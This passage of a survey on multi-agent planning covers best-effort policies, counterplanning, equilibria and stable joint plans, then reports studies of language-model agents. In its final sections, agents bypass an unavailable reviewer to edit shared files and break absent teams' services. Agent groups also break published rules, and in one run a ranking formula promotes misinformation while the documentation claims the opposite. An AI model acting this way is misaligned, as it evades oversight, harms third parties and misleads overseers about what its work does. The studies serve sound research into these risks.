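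A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. One policy strictly dominates another if it succeeds against every behaviour that the other succeeds against, and at least one more. This definition doesn't need probabilities. Aminof and colleagues build a best-effort policy by following a strong policy wherever one exists and, elsewhere, a policy that could succeed. Best-effort policies always exist, and if the agent has a strong policy from the start, its best-effort policies are exactly its strong policies. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) concludes from its experiments that computing a best-effort policy is practical, so an agent need not give up when it cannot guarantee success. *Best-Effort Strategies for Losing States* (2008) compares ways to choose a strategy when none is sure to win, and also favours ruling out dominated strategies.

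This rule ignores how bad a failure is, as the river example shows. If robot 1's goal is to cross at a cost of at most 5, the detour always succeeds, so it is the only best-effort choice. Lowering the limit to 4 reverses the choice, even though the cost of each route is the same, because the detour now never succeeds and the bridge sometimes does. The bridge is then the only best-effort choice, despite the risk of a cost of 10.

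Soft goals avoid such a sharp line. Bui and Jamroga use minimax search to find the plan with the highest guaranteed total value of achieved goals. Suppose an agent has two pieces of cargo to deliver. If it sends both by a road that an opponent can block, it may deliver neither, so it sends one by a safe route if it can, which guarantees that delivery. This approach helps when no plan guarantees every goal, but it doesn't prevent waste. In the river example, costs are already graded, and minimax search still chooses the detour.

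To reduce waste, the planner has to limit what it assumes others might do. According to *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (2019), it is often reasonable to require success only under additional assumptions about the environment. A common one is fairness, which in the hallway means that β won't block α forever. Au and colleagues call a policy strong-cyclic if it always succeeds under this assumption. Here, α can wait and try again. If β gives way half the time, the chance that it blocks α ten times in a row is less than one in a thousand. Fairness is a sensible assumption about a passer-by but not about a guard whose job is to keep α out.

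Jamroga suggests assuming that the other agents have goals of their own and don't merely want to stop the planner. At the river, robot 1 might instead assume that robot 2 takes the detour at least 80% of the time. The bridge then costs at most 2.8 on average. This guarantee depends on that assumption, but even the detour's guarantee of 5 assumes that robot 2 cannot block the detour.

### Blocking an opponent before knowing its goal

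An agent may also want to make sure that an opponent cannot reach its goal. In *Anticipatory Counterplanning*, a terrorist is trying to leave a city by bus, train or plane. The police can put controls on the streets, but they don't know which station she is heading for and may not be able to block all three routes at once. An earlier algorithm waited until her goal was clear, and by then it was often too late to stop her.

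The new algorithm moves the police while they are still uncertain:

1. For each possible goal, it lists the landmarks, which are facts that every plan for that goal needs, such as a certain square being free. It keeps those that the police can make false in time.
2. If all the goals that still seem likely share a landmark, it plans to make that landmark false.
3. Otherwise, it moves the police one step towards the centroid, the position with the lowest average distance to the landmarks. Landmarks that several goals share count for more.
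4. It observes the opponent's next action, updates the list of likely goals and repeats the process.

In the example, the police car first moves one square towards the middle of the map. The terrorist's next step makes the airport an unlikely destination, and her routes to the bus and train stations share a square, which the car can now reach in time. No plan would have stopped her if the car had waited, but moving to the middle would have been a mistake if she had been going to the airport.

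The experiments used 100 random problems in each of four domains. Besides the police problem, a painter spoils blocks to stop a robotic arm from building words, a Martian steals a rover's samples or interrupts its messages, and a company books interviews with graduates to keep a rival from hiring them. The table shows the share of opponents that each method stopped:

| Domain | Wait | Move at random | Pursue a random goal | Move to the centroid |
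|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Blocks | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Rovers | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Hiring | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Anticipation helped least in the rover domain, probably because the Martian can reach any location in one action and gains little from a good position. The paper concludes that moving at random usually beats waiting, but its rounded figures show a difference only in the blocks domain. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from moving in a useful direction.

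The plans in these experiments were weak. The opponent always followed a lowest-cost plan, never changed it, and had a goal on the algorithm's list. An opponent that knew about the algorithm could start towards the wrong station and draw the police car away from the opponent's real route. The algorithm could use a planner that returns only strong counterplans, but it would then find a plan less often.

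## Plans that no agent gains by leaving

A strong plan has to succeed against anything the other agents might do, and often no such plan exists. An equilibrium is a weaker standard, because each agent's plan only has to be a best response to the plans the others are following. Game theorists developed this idea for agents that receive numerical payoffs. Planning researchers had to adapt it, because an agent either reaches its goal or doesn't, and because a plan takes many steps, during which other agents also act.

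### Guarantees instead of payoffs

Bowling and colleagues replace the payoff with a rating of how firmly a joint plan guarantees an agent's goal. In their model, each agent follows a policy that lists the actions it may take in each state. If the policy lists several actions for a state, the agent may take any of them. The joint plan has a separate rating for each agent:

| Rating | Name | What it means for the agent |
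|---|---|---|
| 4 | Perfect | It reaches its goal in a finite number of steps and stays there |
| 3 | Strong | Every possible course of events includes a state in which it has its goal |
| 2 | Strong cyclic | It can always still reach its goal, but might go on missing it for ever |
| 1 | Weak | At least one course of events leads to its goal |
| 0 | None | It cannot reach its goal |

Here, "strong" means strong given the other agents' policies, whereas earlier it meant that a plan works against any behaviour. A joint plan is an equilibrium if no agent can raise its own rating by changing only its own policy.

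In the narrow doorway example, the two equilibria in which one robot goes first and the other waits are perfect for both robots. In a third equilibrium, both robots may either go or wait at every step. This one is only strong cyclic, because the robots might keep blocking each other or both keep waiting. Neither robot can do better by changing its plan alone, since a robot that always goes may keep meeting the other in the doorway, and one that always waits may wait for ever.

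Small changes to the doorway example change the result. If a collision disables both robots, the third joint plan is only weak. It is no longer an equilibrium, because either robot could raise its rating by waiting until the other has gone through. If the door sometimes locks behind the first robot, the two orderly plans are still equilibria, but the second robot has only a chance of getting in. It can't improve on that by changing only its own plan, so an equilibrium can be very unequal.

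The ratings leave out probabilities, so a plan that succeeds once in a hundred attempts and one that succeeds ninety-nine times can both be rated weak. Without probabilities, Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium no longer applies. Bowling and colleagues believe they have found a problem with no equilibrium, though they call it contrived. Problems in which the agents form a team or have directly opposed goals always have at least one equilibrium.

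Finding an equilibrium is hard because the definition requires comparing each agent's policy with every alternative. Five true-or-false facts can describe up to 32 states. With 32 states and two possible actions in each, an agent has 2³² (about 4.3 billion) policies, even if each policy lists only one action per state.

### How the electrician gains by returning the ladder

Ben Larbi and colleagues adapt equilibrium to plans that are fixed lists of actions. For each pair of plans, they work out a satisfaction profile, which is the set of results that different orders of the agents' steps can produce. Two agents have four possible results (both succeed, neither does, only the first does, or only the second does), so 15 profiles are possible.

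They sort these profiles into five classes from each agent's point of view: always satisfied (a score of 4), mutual interest (3), dependence (2), antagonism (1) and always dissatisfied (0). In the ladder room, each robot can either keep the ladder when it finishes or release it. Working out the profiles gives these scores, with the electrician's first:

| | Painter keeps the ladder | Painter releases the ladder |
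|---|---|---|
| **Electrician keeps the ladder** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Electrician releases the ladder** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

If the electrician keeps the ladder, the painter fails whatever order the robots act in. The electrician succeeds only in some orders, and the painter has no reason to help bring one about. If the electrician releases the ladder, one order satisfies both robots, so the painter has a reason to let the electrician go first. Releasing the ladder is therefore the electrician's best response to either of the painter's plans, although its own goal doesn't require it.

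The same table shows each plan's security level, which is its lowest score against any of the other agent's plans. For the electrician, keeping the ladder has a security level of 2 and releasing it has a security level of 3, so a cautious electrician would also release the ladder.

The scores don't reflect how many orders turn out well. When both robots release the ladder, only one order in twenty satisfies both, but the score would still be 3 if nineteen did. Ignoring this number makes sense if the robots can agree on an order once they have chosen their plans, but not if they have to leave the order to chance. Crosby also objects that the method has to examine every pair of plans and every way of interleaving them. A single pair of ten-step plans can interleave in 184,756 ways.

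### Three equilibria at the river

At the river, each robot receives a penalty of 1 for using the bridge alone, 10 if both use it and 5 for taking the detour. Each robot's best response is whichever route the other does not take, so there are two equilibria in which one robot uses the bridge and the other takes the detour.

In the third equilibrium, both robots choose at random. Suppose robot 1 takes the bridge with probability p. Robot 2's average cost on the bridge is then 10p + (1 − p), or 1 + 9p. Robot 2 is willing to choose at random only if this equals the 5 that it would pay for the detour:

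1 + 9p = 5, so p = 4/9

By symmetry, robot 2 also takes the bridge with probability 4/9. Both robots take the bridge about 20% of the time (16/81), both take the detour about 31%, and they choose different routes only about 49%.

| Equilibrium | Robot 1's average cost | Robot 2's average cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 takes the bridge, robot 2 the detour | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Robot 1 takes the detour, robot 2 the bridge | 5 | 1 | 6 |
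| Each takes the bridge with probability 4/9 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The random equilibrium treats the robots equally, but each pays as much on average as it would by always taking the detour.

The main weakness of equilibrium as a guide to action is that a robot can know all three equilibria and still not know which route to take. If each robot follows the equilibrium it likes best, both take the bridge and pay 10, because their plans come from different equilibria and don't form one together. Bowling and colleagues conclude that agents need some form of communication or coordination to choose between equilibria.

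At the river, the robots can decide who takes the bridge by flipping a coin that both can see. Robot 1 takes it on heads and robot 2 on tails, so each robot's average cost is 3. Nobody has to enforce the result, because a robot that ignores the coin while the other follows it raises its own cost. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium.

### When a whole group can leave

Equilibrium raises a different problem when agents exchange favours. Suppose the two delivery agents from Crosby's thesis each value having their own parcel delivered at 10, and each action costs 1. Each agent gets 10 − 4 = 6 if they deliver each other's parcels, but only 10 − 6 = 4 if each delivers its own.

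The swap is not a Nash equilibrium. While B is delivering A's parcel, A can do nothing and get 10. The same is true for B when A is delivering B's parcel. If each delivers its own parcel, neither can gain by changing its plan alone, so that is an equilibrium, though both would prefer the swap.

In coalition-planning games, one version of the planning games that Brafman and colleagues introduced, each agent has a goal, a reward for reaching it and a cost for each action. Crosby defines a joint plan as stable if no group of one or more agents could make all its members strictly better off by carrying out a different plan on its own. This definition assumes that agents outside the group do nothing.

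The swap is stable under this condition because if A leaves, B stops delivering A's parcel, and A can get only 4 by delivering it alone. The condition is stricter than Nash equilibrium in that it applies to groups as well as single agents, but less strict in that an agent that leaves loses all the others' help.

Crosby points out that the assumption about the remaining agents can give strange results, such as making a wasteful plan stable. Suppose that A keeps its side of a swap but then takes an unnecessarily long route with its last parcel. A should be able to shorten the route without affecting B. But if A changes its plan alone, B is assumed to stop helping. If they change the plan together, B is no better off, so the change doesn't count.

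In another of Crosby's examples, the agents' only bridge collapses after one crossing. B can deliver its own parcel by crossing it, but A can then no longer deliver anything. The best arrangement is for A to deliver both parcels while B leaves the bridge alone. But no plan is stable:

1. If A is to deliver both parcels, A gains by delivering only its own, because B by assumption does nothing.
2. If A is to deliver only its own parcel, B gains by crossing the bridge with its parcel.
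3. If B is to deliver only its own parcel, both gain by agreeing that A will deliver both, which leads back to the first plan.

Crosby solves this by assuming that the remaining agents respond with a stable plan of their own. If A tries to deliver only its own parcel, B will cross the bridge first and A will get nothing. A therefore keeps to the agreement, and the first plan is stable. But checking a plan this way takes far more work, because the planner has to solve a smaller problem for every group that might leave.

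The work is manageable in problems that Crosby calls safe, in which agents that improve their own plans never make the others worse off. The planner first finds the cost for each agent of reaching its goal alone, and sets this as the agent's limit. It then looks for the joint plan with the lowest total cost that reaches every goal and keeps each agent within its limit. Each delivery agent has a limit of 6, and the swap has a cost of 4 for each. If both parcels were on A's side, the limits would prevent the planner from making A deliver both. Even so, Metric-FF, a well-known planner that can handle such limits, often failed on these problems because the limits create many dead ends in the search.

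Brafman and colleagues instead restricted which agents can affect which others. They represent these effects as a graph, with an arrow from one agent to another if the first can create or destroy a condition that the second needs. If the arrows never form a loop, a program can find a stable plan in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The program starts with the agents that depend on no others. Each agent keeps only its most profitable plans, and the agents that depend on it then discard any plan that needs something it no longer offers.

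Suppose a truck needs a guard to open a gate. If two of the guard's possible rounds take equal effort and one includes opening the gate, the guard keeps both as options, and the truck can ask for the one it needs. If opening the gate takes any extra effort, the guard drops that round, and the truck has to drive around the gate.

The restriction rules out much of the cooperation that makes these games interesting. When two agents trade favours, each depends on the other, so the arrows form a loop. None of the three example problems that introduce Crosby's thesis satisfies the restriction.

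If agents can pay one another, they can share the gains from a joint plan, but there may be no stable way to divide them. Suppose any two of three robots can do a job worth 6, and the third adds nothing. However the three divide the 6, some pair gets at most 4 in total and could leave and earn the full 6 without the third robot. In *Transferable Utility Planning Games*, Brafman and colleagues identify classes of problem in which a program can efficiently determine whether a stable division exists.

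### Letting each agent replan in turn

A planner can also look for an equilibrium by improving one agent's plan at a time. Jonsson and Rovatsos (2011), in *Scaling Up Multiagent Planning*, call this best-response planning. It works as follows:

1. Start with any joint plan that reaches every agent's goal.
2. Choose one agent and keep all the others' actions as they are, each at its scheduled time.
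3. Use an ordinary single-agent planner to find the agent's lowest-cost plan that fits around those actions.
4. Put the new plan into the joint plan and move on to the next agent.
5. Stop when a whole round brings no improvement.

The planner never has to search through every combination of the agents' actions, because only one agent's plan changes at a time.

Jonsson and Rovatsos prove that the process ends in a Nash equilibrium for what they call congestion planning problems. In these, each agent can reach its goal alone, and agents affect one another only through the cost of shared resources, which depends on how many of them use a resource at the same time. The proof uses a quantity called a potential:

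Φ = Σ (c(1) + c(2) + … + c(n)) + Σ d

The first sum is over resources, where n is the number of agents using a resource and c(k) is each user's cost when there are k users. The second adds up any costs that depend only on an agent's own actions. When one agent changes its plan, Φ changes by exactly as much as that agent's cost. Every such change that lowers the agent's cost therefore lowers Φ, so the process cannot return to an earlier joint plan.

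The river example fits this model. The potential Φ is 1 + 10 = 11 if both robots take the bridge, 5 + 5 = 10 if both take the detour, and 1 + 5 = 6 if they take different routes. Suppose both start on the bridge and robot 1 replans first. It switches to the detour and saves 5, and Φ also falls by 5, from 11 to 6. Robot 2 then has no reason to move.

The starting plan and the order of replanning decide which equilibrium the robots reach. If both start on the bridge, the robot that replans first ends up with the detour, but if both start on the detour, it gets the bridge. The robots must also take turns, because if they replan at the same time, both move from the bridge to the detour, then both move back, and they keep switching forever.

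Outside congestion problems, agents that take turns changing their plans may never settle. Suppose robot 1 uses less energy when it follows robot 2, which shelters it from the wind, but robot 2 uses less energy when it travels alone. If there are two routes, robot 1 keeps switching to robot 2's route and robot 2 keeps switching away.

In step 3, each new plan must also leave the other agents' actions possible and still achieve any goal that involves facts more than one agent can change. In the delivery swap, A therefore could not drop B's parcel when it replans, although doing so would save A 4. The method in effect holds agents to the help they have already promised, so outside congestion problems, a joint plan that survives every round may still be one that an agent would gain by leaving.

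Jonsson and Rovatsos tested the method on randomly generated computer networks, in which each agent sends a packet and the cost of a link rises steeply once traffic exceeds its capacity. The table gives averages over five networks for the first two rows and ten for the last:

| Agents | Network nodes | Total cost at the start | Total cost at the end | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 595 | 435 | 4.4 |
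| 200 | 100 | 1,997 | 1,124 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 2,828,941 | 9,344 | 7.4 |

The largest saving came in the most crowded network, where the agents had first planned without considering one another. With 200 agents, the process took just under an hour.

They also tried the process on three standard types of planning problem in which agents' actions affect one another more directly, so the proof doesn't apply. It still ended within three rounds whenever the planner could solve the individual problems. In one delivery problem, it shortened the plan from 20 steps to 9 at the same total cost. But one of the two planners failed on the delivery problems, and the other failed on the rover problems.

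### Sharing journeys on British public transport

Hrnčíř and Rovatsos applied best-response planning to their travellers on British trains and coaches. The 2010 timetable data contained 240,590 connections, too many for any planner of the time, so their program worked in three phases. It first found each traveller's quickest route on a simplified map with 8,688 connections and no departure times. The travellers then replanned in turn on the same map. Finally, the program looked for actual services that fitted the resulting routes.

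The data didn't include fares, so Hrnčíř and Rovatsos based costs on journey times and assumed a group discount. On a stretch that n people share, each pays

(0.8/n + 0.2) × the cost of travelling alone

Three people who share a whole journey each save 53%. The researchers note that many real transport systems may not offer such discounts.

The program was tested in 1,400 experiments, 40 for each combination of five scenarios and seven numbers of travellers, from 2 to 14. The scenarios covered Scotland, central Britain, or central and southern Britain, and two of them included coaches as well as trains. The travellers in each experiment were all going in roughly the same direction, so they had a reasonable chance of being able to share. After the second phase, 99.4% of them had a route, but finding a suitable timetable was harder. The program found suitable services for 70% of three-person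 groups on trains in central Britain, but for fewer than half of groups of five or more, and for almost none of eight. Only about 15% of groups of three or four had a timetable that lengthened their journeys by less than 30%.

The study shows that the method can handle a large, realistic network. It took up to an hour for 14 travellers in the largest scenario, and the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of travellers. The evidence that travellers would accept the final plans is weaker. The proof of convergence requires lowest-cost routes, but the second-phase planner didn't guarantee them. The third phase minimised the group's total travel time without checking whether anyone would now prefer to travel alone. A route that was an equilibrium on the simplified map could include a two-hour wait on the real timetable.

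### Deciding who waits

Agents whose plans clash can switch to other plans or delay some of their actions. *Game-Theoretic Approach for Non-Cooperative Planning* (Jordán and Onaindia, 2015) models these choices as two connected games. In the outer game, each agent chooses one of a few ready-made plans. For each combination of plans, an inner game determines the schedule. In that game, each agent either takes its next action or waits at every step.

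The inner game uses subgame perfect equilibrium, a stricter form of equilibrium that takes account of time. Suppose robot 1 reaches the river first and robot 2 can see which way it goes. Robot 2 might threaten to take the bridge whatever happens. If robot 1 believes this, its best response is the detour, and the two plans form a Nash equilibrium. But if robot 1 takes the bridge anyway, robot 2 would lose 10 by carrying out its threat and only 5 by going round. A subgame perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring each agent's plan to be a best response from every point the game could reach. To find one, the program starts with the last decisions and works backwards.

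In Jordán and Onaindia's experiments, two agents each receive 10 points per goal and lose 1 point for each step their plan takes, including delays. In the first problem, each agent has one plan that reaches both its goals and two that reach only one. In equilibrium, both choose the plan that reaches two goals and wait two steps, so neither has to give up a goal because their plans clash. Their payoffs are 15 and 16.

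The second problem resembles the river. Each agent can reach both its goals with a fast plan of two steps or a slow plan of four. These are the payoffs, leaving out the plans that reach only one goal:

| | B's fast plan | B's slow plan |
|---|---|---|
| **A's fast plan** | Impossible | 15, 14 |
| **A's slow plan** | 14, 15 | 14, 14 |

The two fast plans clash, and no delay can fix this. In two of the equilibria, one agent uses its fast plan and the other its slow one. Jordán and Onaindia also report a third, in which each agent chooses its fast plan with probability 0.001. If the clash had a payoff of minus infinity, as they state, neither agent would risk it at all. The probability of 0.001 suggests that their software used a loss of roughly 1,000 points instead.

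They then raised the penalty for each step of delay from 1 to 3.5. They report that the only equilibrium is for both agents to use their slow plans, which gives each a payoff of 9. They also point out that if A uses its slow plan and B settles for a single goal, A gets 16 and B still gets 9. But by the figures in their own table, this second pair of plans is also an equilibrium, since B gains nothing by switching and A has no better response. The example therefore shows that an agent can be indifferent between two plans that make a large difference to another agent, not that self-interest forces the agents into the worse result.

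When either agent could wait to avoid a clash, the result can depend on which one moves first in the inner game. Jordán and Onaindia choose the order at random to reduce the advantage it gives. They say the method suits only small problems, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially.

### What these methods take for granted

The quality of an equilibrium plan depends on how accurately it predicts the other agents' actions. Suppose robot 1 takes the bridge because it expects robot 2 to take the detour. If robot 2's goal is to delay robot 1, it will take the bridge as well. Even if robot 1 knows robot 2's goal, it may be wrong about robot 2's costs. If flooding has raised robot 2's cost for the detour to 12, robot 2 will take the bridge whatever robot 1 does, and each robot will incur a cost of 10.

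The random equilibrium is especially sensitive to such errors, because each robot's probabilities depend on the other's costs. If robot 2's cost for the detour is 7 instead of 5, robot 1 has to take the bridge with probability 2/3 instead of 4/9, even though its own costs are the same.

In some equilibria, an agent's planned action remains its best choice even if another agent sometimes acts irrationally. If robot 2 plans to take the detour but takes the bridge by mistake with probability e, robot 1's average cost on the bridge is 1 + 9e. The bridge is still robot 1's best choice as long as e is below 4/9, or about 44%. There is also some evidence that artificial agents behave as equilibrium predicts. For example, language models defected in *CoopEval*'s one-off social dilemmas.

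Nash equilibrium also requires only that no agent gains by changing its plan alone. Suppose that two travellers share a 70-minute route, which counts as 0.6 × 70 = 42 minutes for each under Hrnčíř and Rovatsos's discount. If one switched alone to a 60-minute route to the same destination, that traveller's trip would count as the full 60 minutes. If they switched together, it would count as only 36 minutes for each. Sharing the slower route is therefore an equilibrium, but two travellers who can talk to each other would switch.

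In an open system, where agents from different owners come and go, the assumption that goals and costs are known is the hardest to defend, because owners may have good reasons to keep both private. Agents may also follow faulty or outdated programs, so no agent can assume that the others are rational. One owner may also control several agents and change all their plans at once, so a test of whether any agent gains by changing its plan alone would miss a firm that gains by rerouting its whole fleet.

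Best-response planning for congestion problems needs less information than the other methods, because an agent only has to know how many others will use each resource at each step, not what they want. The others must still announce their plans truthfully and keep to them while the agent replans. In an open system, there may be nobody who can make the agents take turns replanning, and each new arrival can change everyone's best response.

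## What goes wrong when cooperation is wrongly assumed

A plan that relies on another agent contains a prediction about that agent. If the prediction is wrong, the damage depends largely on when the planner finds out and what it can still do then.

### Four ways for help to fail

Suppose robot A has to bring a pallet to a loading dock by 12:00. The direct aisle takes 10 minutes, but a crate that only robot B can move blocks it halfway along. A detour takes 40 minutes and requires no help. A's planner assumes that the robots share a goal, so it chooses the aisle, and at 11:00 A asks B to move the crate.

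B may ignore the request. A then sees no reply and an unmoved crate, as it would if B were busy or the message had been lost. A can recover by replanning if it stops waiting in time to leave for the detour by 11:20 and its planner stops assuming that B will help. After an hour without a reply, a planner like Konolige and Nilsson's, which assumes that every request works, could still produce the same plan of asking B.

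B may instead report at 11:15 that it has moved the crate when it has not. A can't tell that the report is false, so it sets off down the aisle. It reaches the crate at 11:20, gets back to the start at 11:25, and arrives at the dock by the detour at 12:05. A replans too late because it discovers that the report is false only by relying on it. An agent that never has to rely on a false report directly may never discover the truth, as with the postal robot whose partner claimed to have a letter for a distant house.

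A promise can fail in a similar way. Suppose B promises at 11:10 to move the crate by 11:30, and doesn't. A has no evidence of a problem until 11:30, and taking the detour then would get it to the dock at 12:10. If B had promised to finish by 11:15, A could have waited and still had time for the detour. Keeping part of a promise can be worse than keeping none of it. If B piles other goods on the detour to make room for the crate and then stops, both routes are closed and no new plan will work.

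Finally, an agent may pursue its own goal using resources it shares with others. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) gives an example in which several software services share a message queue. The queue can handle 1,200 messages per second, or ten units of 120. An agent raises one service's allocation from two units to six without adding capacity. The same capacity is now split into 14 units of about 86 messages each, so every other service loses more than a quarter of its throughput.

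The service with six units works well, so nothing prompts its planner to replan. Another service's planner can detect a slowdown but not its cause. It could raise its own allocation, but if every service triples its units, each is back where it started. To fix the problem, somebody has to look at the whole queue and add capacity or limit what each service can take.

### Favours that bypass the reviewer

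The queue example comes from an experiment on agents that help one another without being told to. Choudhury and colleagues built FavorBench, a set of small software projects in which two language-model agents, Alice and Bob, work on separate tasks. Each earns points only for its own task. Alice's task always needs a change to a file Bob owns, while Bob's task needs only his own files, so he cannot expect a favour in return. Other teams' services depend on some of the same files, but no agent represents those teams.

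The system stops agents from editing files they don't own. They are told to send requests for such edits to a reviewer, a simple program that approves only harmless changes. In each run of twelve tasks, the reviewer responds during the first two and is unavailable for the other ten. Bob can still edit his own file for Alice, and the researchers call this a favour if it bypasses the reviewer.

Five of the last ten tasks are traps, in which the obvious change breaks an absent team's service but a more careful one would serve Alice just as well. For example, Bob's obvious change is to raise a page limit from 100 to 1,000 for every service, but he could instead add a separate limit for Alice's. In the other five, no absent service depends on the change. The researchers decided whether a favour did harm by undoing it and checking whether the absent team's tests then passed.

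They tested four models, with 50 runs for each model and type of warm-up. The first two tasks were either harmless or traps in which the reviewer rejected harmful changes. The harm columns cover only favours on trap tasks:

| Model | Tasks with a favour, harmless warm-up | Favours that did harm | Tasks with a favour, trap warm-up | Favours that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 70.2% | 49.7% | 67.2% | 25.0% |
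| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60.4% | 70.3% | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 43.2% | 75.2% | 34.0% | 42.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29.0% | 0.0% | 29.2% | 1.4% |

The type of warm-up greatly affected harm for the first three models, even though the ten later tasks were the same. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did fewer favours and nearly always chose a safe change, so favours don't have to be harmful.

Bob often helped without a direct request. DeepSeek's Alice asked him in fewer than 10% of tasks, and Bob volunteered more than 80% of the favours in that model's runs. In these cases, he saw Alice's message to the reviewer in the shared channel and made the change himself.

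When Bob didn't make the change, he rarely refused clearly. Across all the models, he refused explicitly in 1.4% of tasks, approved the change in words without making it in 19.4%, and did neither in 32.3%. His verbal approval was not a promise to make the change, and the workflow required him to leave the edit to the reviewer. In one run, Bob said he had no objection to a change but left it alone, and Alice got stuck repeatedly asking the unavailable reviewer to approve it, just as robot A gets stuck if it keeps asking B.

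Choudhury and colleagues also adapted CooperBench, which uses feature requests from real open-source projects. In their version, the reviewer was always unavailable, and Bob could either edit his file or approve Alice's pending change. Models did favours in 46.5% to 89.0% of tasks, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest rate on this test and the lowest on FavorBench, so a model's rate on one benchmark is a poor guide to how often it will do favours elsewhere. The CooperBench tasks have no absent teams, so they provide no evidence about harm.

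The experiment measures what agents do when the proper review process stays unavailable and one of them cannot finish without help. In a separate comparison, keeping the reviewer available throughout reduced the favour rate from 54% to zero. The rule about review was also clearer for Alice than for Bob, because the instructions told agents how to get changes to files they did not own, and Bob was editing a file he owned. Some of the favours may therefore reflect a gap in the instructions more than a willingness to evade them.

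### Two opposite mistakes

A planner can count on help that doesn't come, or it can overlook help that agents give one another at a third party's expense. Correcting the first mistake can lead to the second. For example, a planner that models Bob as self-interested, like the guard who won't open the gate for the truck, would predict that Bob does no favours, because he gains nothing from them and they use up turns he could spend on his own task.

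Bob helps more often when he has more turns. With GPT-6 Luna, he did favours in 86% of tasks when he had 15 turns, in 43% when he had eight, and in none when he had four. Four turns were enough for him to help, since an explicit instruction to do so raised the rate to 87%. Alice therefore can't rely on Bob's help, which may disappear when he is busy, and the absent teams can't trust him to leave their services alone.

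One of the two mistakes is also easier to notice. If Bob doesn't help, Alice notices because her task remains unfinished. But if he helps and breaks an absent team's service, the tests that he and Alice can run still pass, so neither has a reason to look for a problem.

Agents have also coordinated without permission outside such benchmarks. Choudhury and colleagues point to an incident that OpenAI described in August 2026.

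In other cases, an agent appears to belong to a team but has a different aim. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Terrarium*, study groups of language-model agents that have a joint objective, such as a good meeting schedule, but also hold private data. They point out that these agents typically assume everyone's actions serve the joint objective. Checking this may not be feasible, because an action can serve another purpose and still look valid.

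Nakamura and colleagues include a hostile participant in their experiments and conclude that one is enough to misalign the whole group, but their measurements give little support to such a strong claim. The group's average score fell only from 81.8 to 81.7, a drop they do not consider significant. The evidence on privacy is stronger, since an agent revealed private information despite an instruction to keep it secret. A team can therefore suffer a serious loss that its joint score doesn't measure.

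### Whether serving each principal serves the organisation

Giving each agent a clear task from its own principal avoids these problems only if every interest that matters is part of some agent's task, and if agents can complete one task without damaging another. Organisations may hope this approach is enough, reasoning that their work consists of such tasks and that they will get what they need if every agent completes its own.

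FavorBench shows how both conditions can fail. Bob completed his own task 98.2% of the time, and his favours usually allowed Alice to complete hers, so both agents usually served their principals. Yet 43.7% of the favours on trap tasks broke a service belonging to a team in the organisation that had no agent present.

One answer is to give every agent the whole organisation's goal, including its limits on how to pursue it. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared each group of agents that shared a goal with a single agent running on the same model. They used twelve tasks in which agents could improve business results by breaking the rules of behaviour that the model's developer had published for it. "Aligned" here means following those rules.

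Ten of the tasks were for a simulated consultancy. Its agents had roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern, and emailed one another until one wrote a proposal for the client. In one task, a bank wanted 25% more profit from lending. Its data showed that the most profitable customers often included poorer households and members of some minorities, who extended their loans or paid late fees. An agent working alone refused to target these customers and suggested fairer products, but a group of agents proposed looking for customers in postcodes with household incomes below $45,000 and preparing documents in case regulators objected.

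The other two tasks were for a software team in which a project manager divided the work and coding agents approved one another's changes. One program had to recommend news articles that would attract many views without spreading misinformation. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, without spending too much.

The table shows how much higher or lower the groups scored than single agents, on scales from 0 to 1, with two of Anthropic's models:

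| Task | Business score, Opus 4.1 | Rules score, Opus 4.1 | Business score, Opus 4.5 | Rules score, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With the older model, Opus 4.1, groups got better business results than single agents on all three tasks but followed the rules less closely. With Opus 4.5, the gap in rule-following nearly disappeared on the consultancy and sepsis tasks, but most of the groups' business advantage disappeared too. On the news task, Opus 4.5 followed the rules more closely than Opus 4.1 both alone and in groups, and the gap between single agents and groups stayed the same.

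Language models scored the consultancy proposals, and they may have merely rewarded cautious wording or refusals. Single agents did refuse more often, and a refusal earned high marks for following the rules. But when Shen and colleagues removed the refusals for Opus 4.1, the gap between single agents and groups only fell from 2.92 points to 2.27, on a scale from 1 to 7. They also asked people to rate 74 proposals by the consequences of carrying them out. Single agents averaged 0.72 and groups 0.38. Each proposal had only one rater, and the raters were not specialists in ethics.

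The groups may have done worse partly because agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, worked on their part without considering the rules. Some agents with broader roles raised concerns, but others ignored their emails and later stopped writing to them. A group can carry on without a member that objects, whereas the work stops when a single agent refuses. These explanations come from reading transcripts, so they are less certain than the differences in scores.

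In one run of the news task, an agent wrote in the documentation that the program would minimise misinformation. A different agent wrote the ranking code, which calculated each article's priority as

0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

The program therefore put the articles most likely to be false at the top. They made up 88% of its 50 recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent's program. Both programs failed, since the client had asked for less than 5%, but the group's documentation would also have misled anyone who relied on it about what its program did. This could happen without any agent lying. The documentation had also relaxed the client's limit to 20%.

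The gap did not appear with every model. Claude Sonnet 4 had large gaps like those of Opus 4.1. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on the rules both alone and in groups. Groups of GPT-5 mini agents often got worse business results than a single agent because they failed to format their emails correctly. Shen and colleagues scored the GPT models mainly against Anthropic's rules, but a rubric based on OpenAI's own published rules also showed gaps in only some scenarios. All five models date from 2025, so the gaps may be a different size in current models. The results still refute the general claim that a group of well-behaved agents must be well behaved.

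### How well the remedies work

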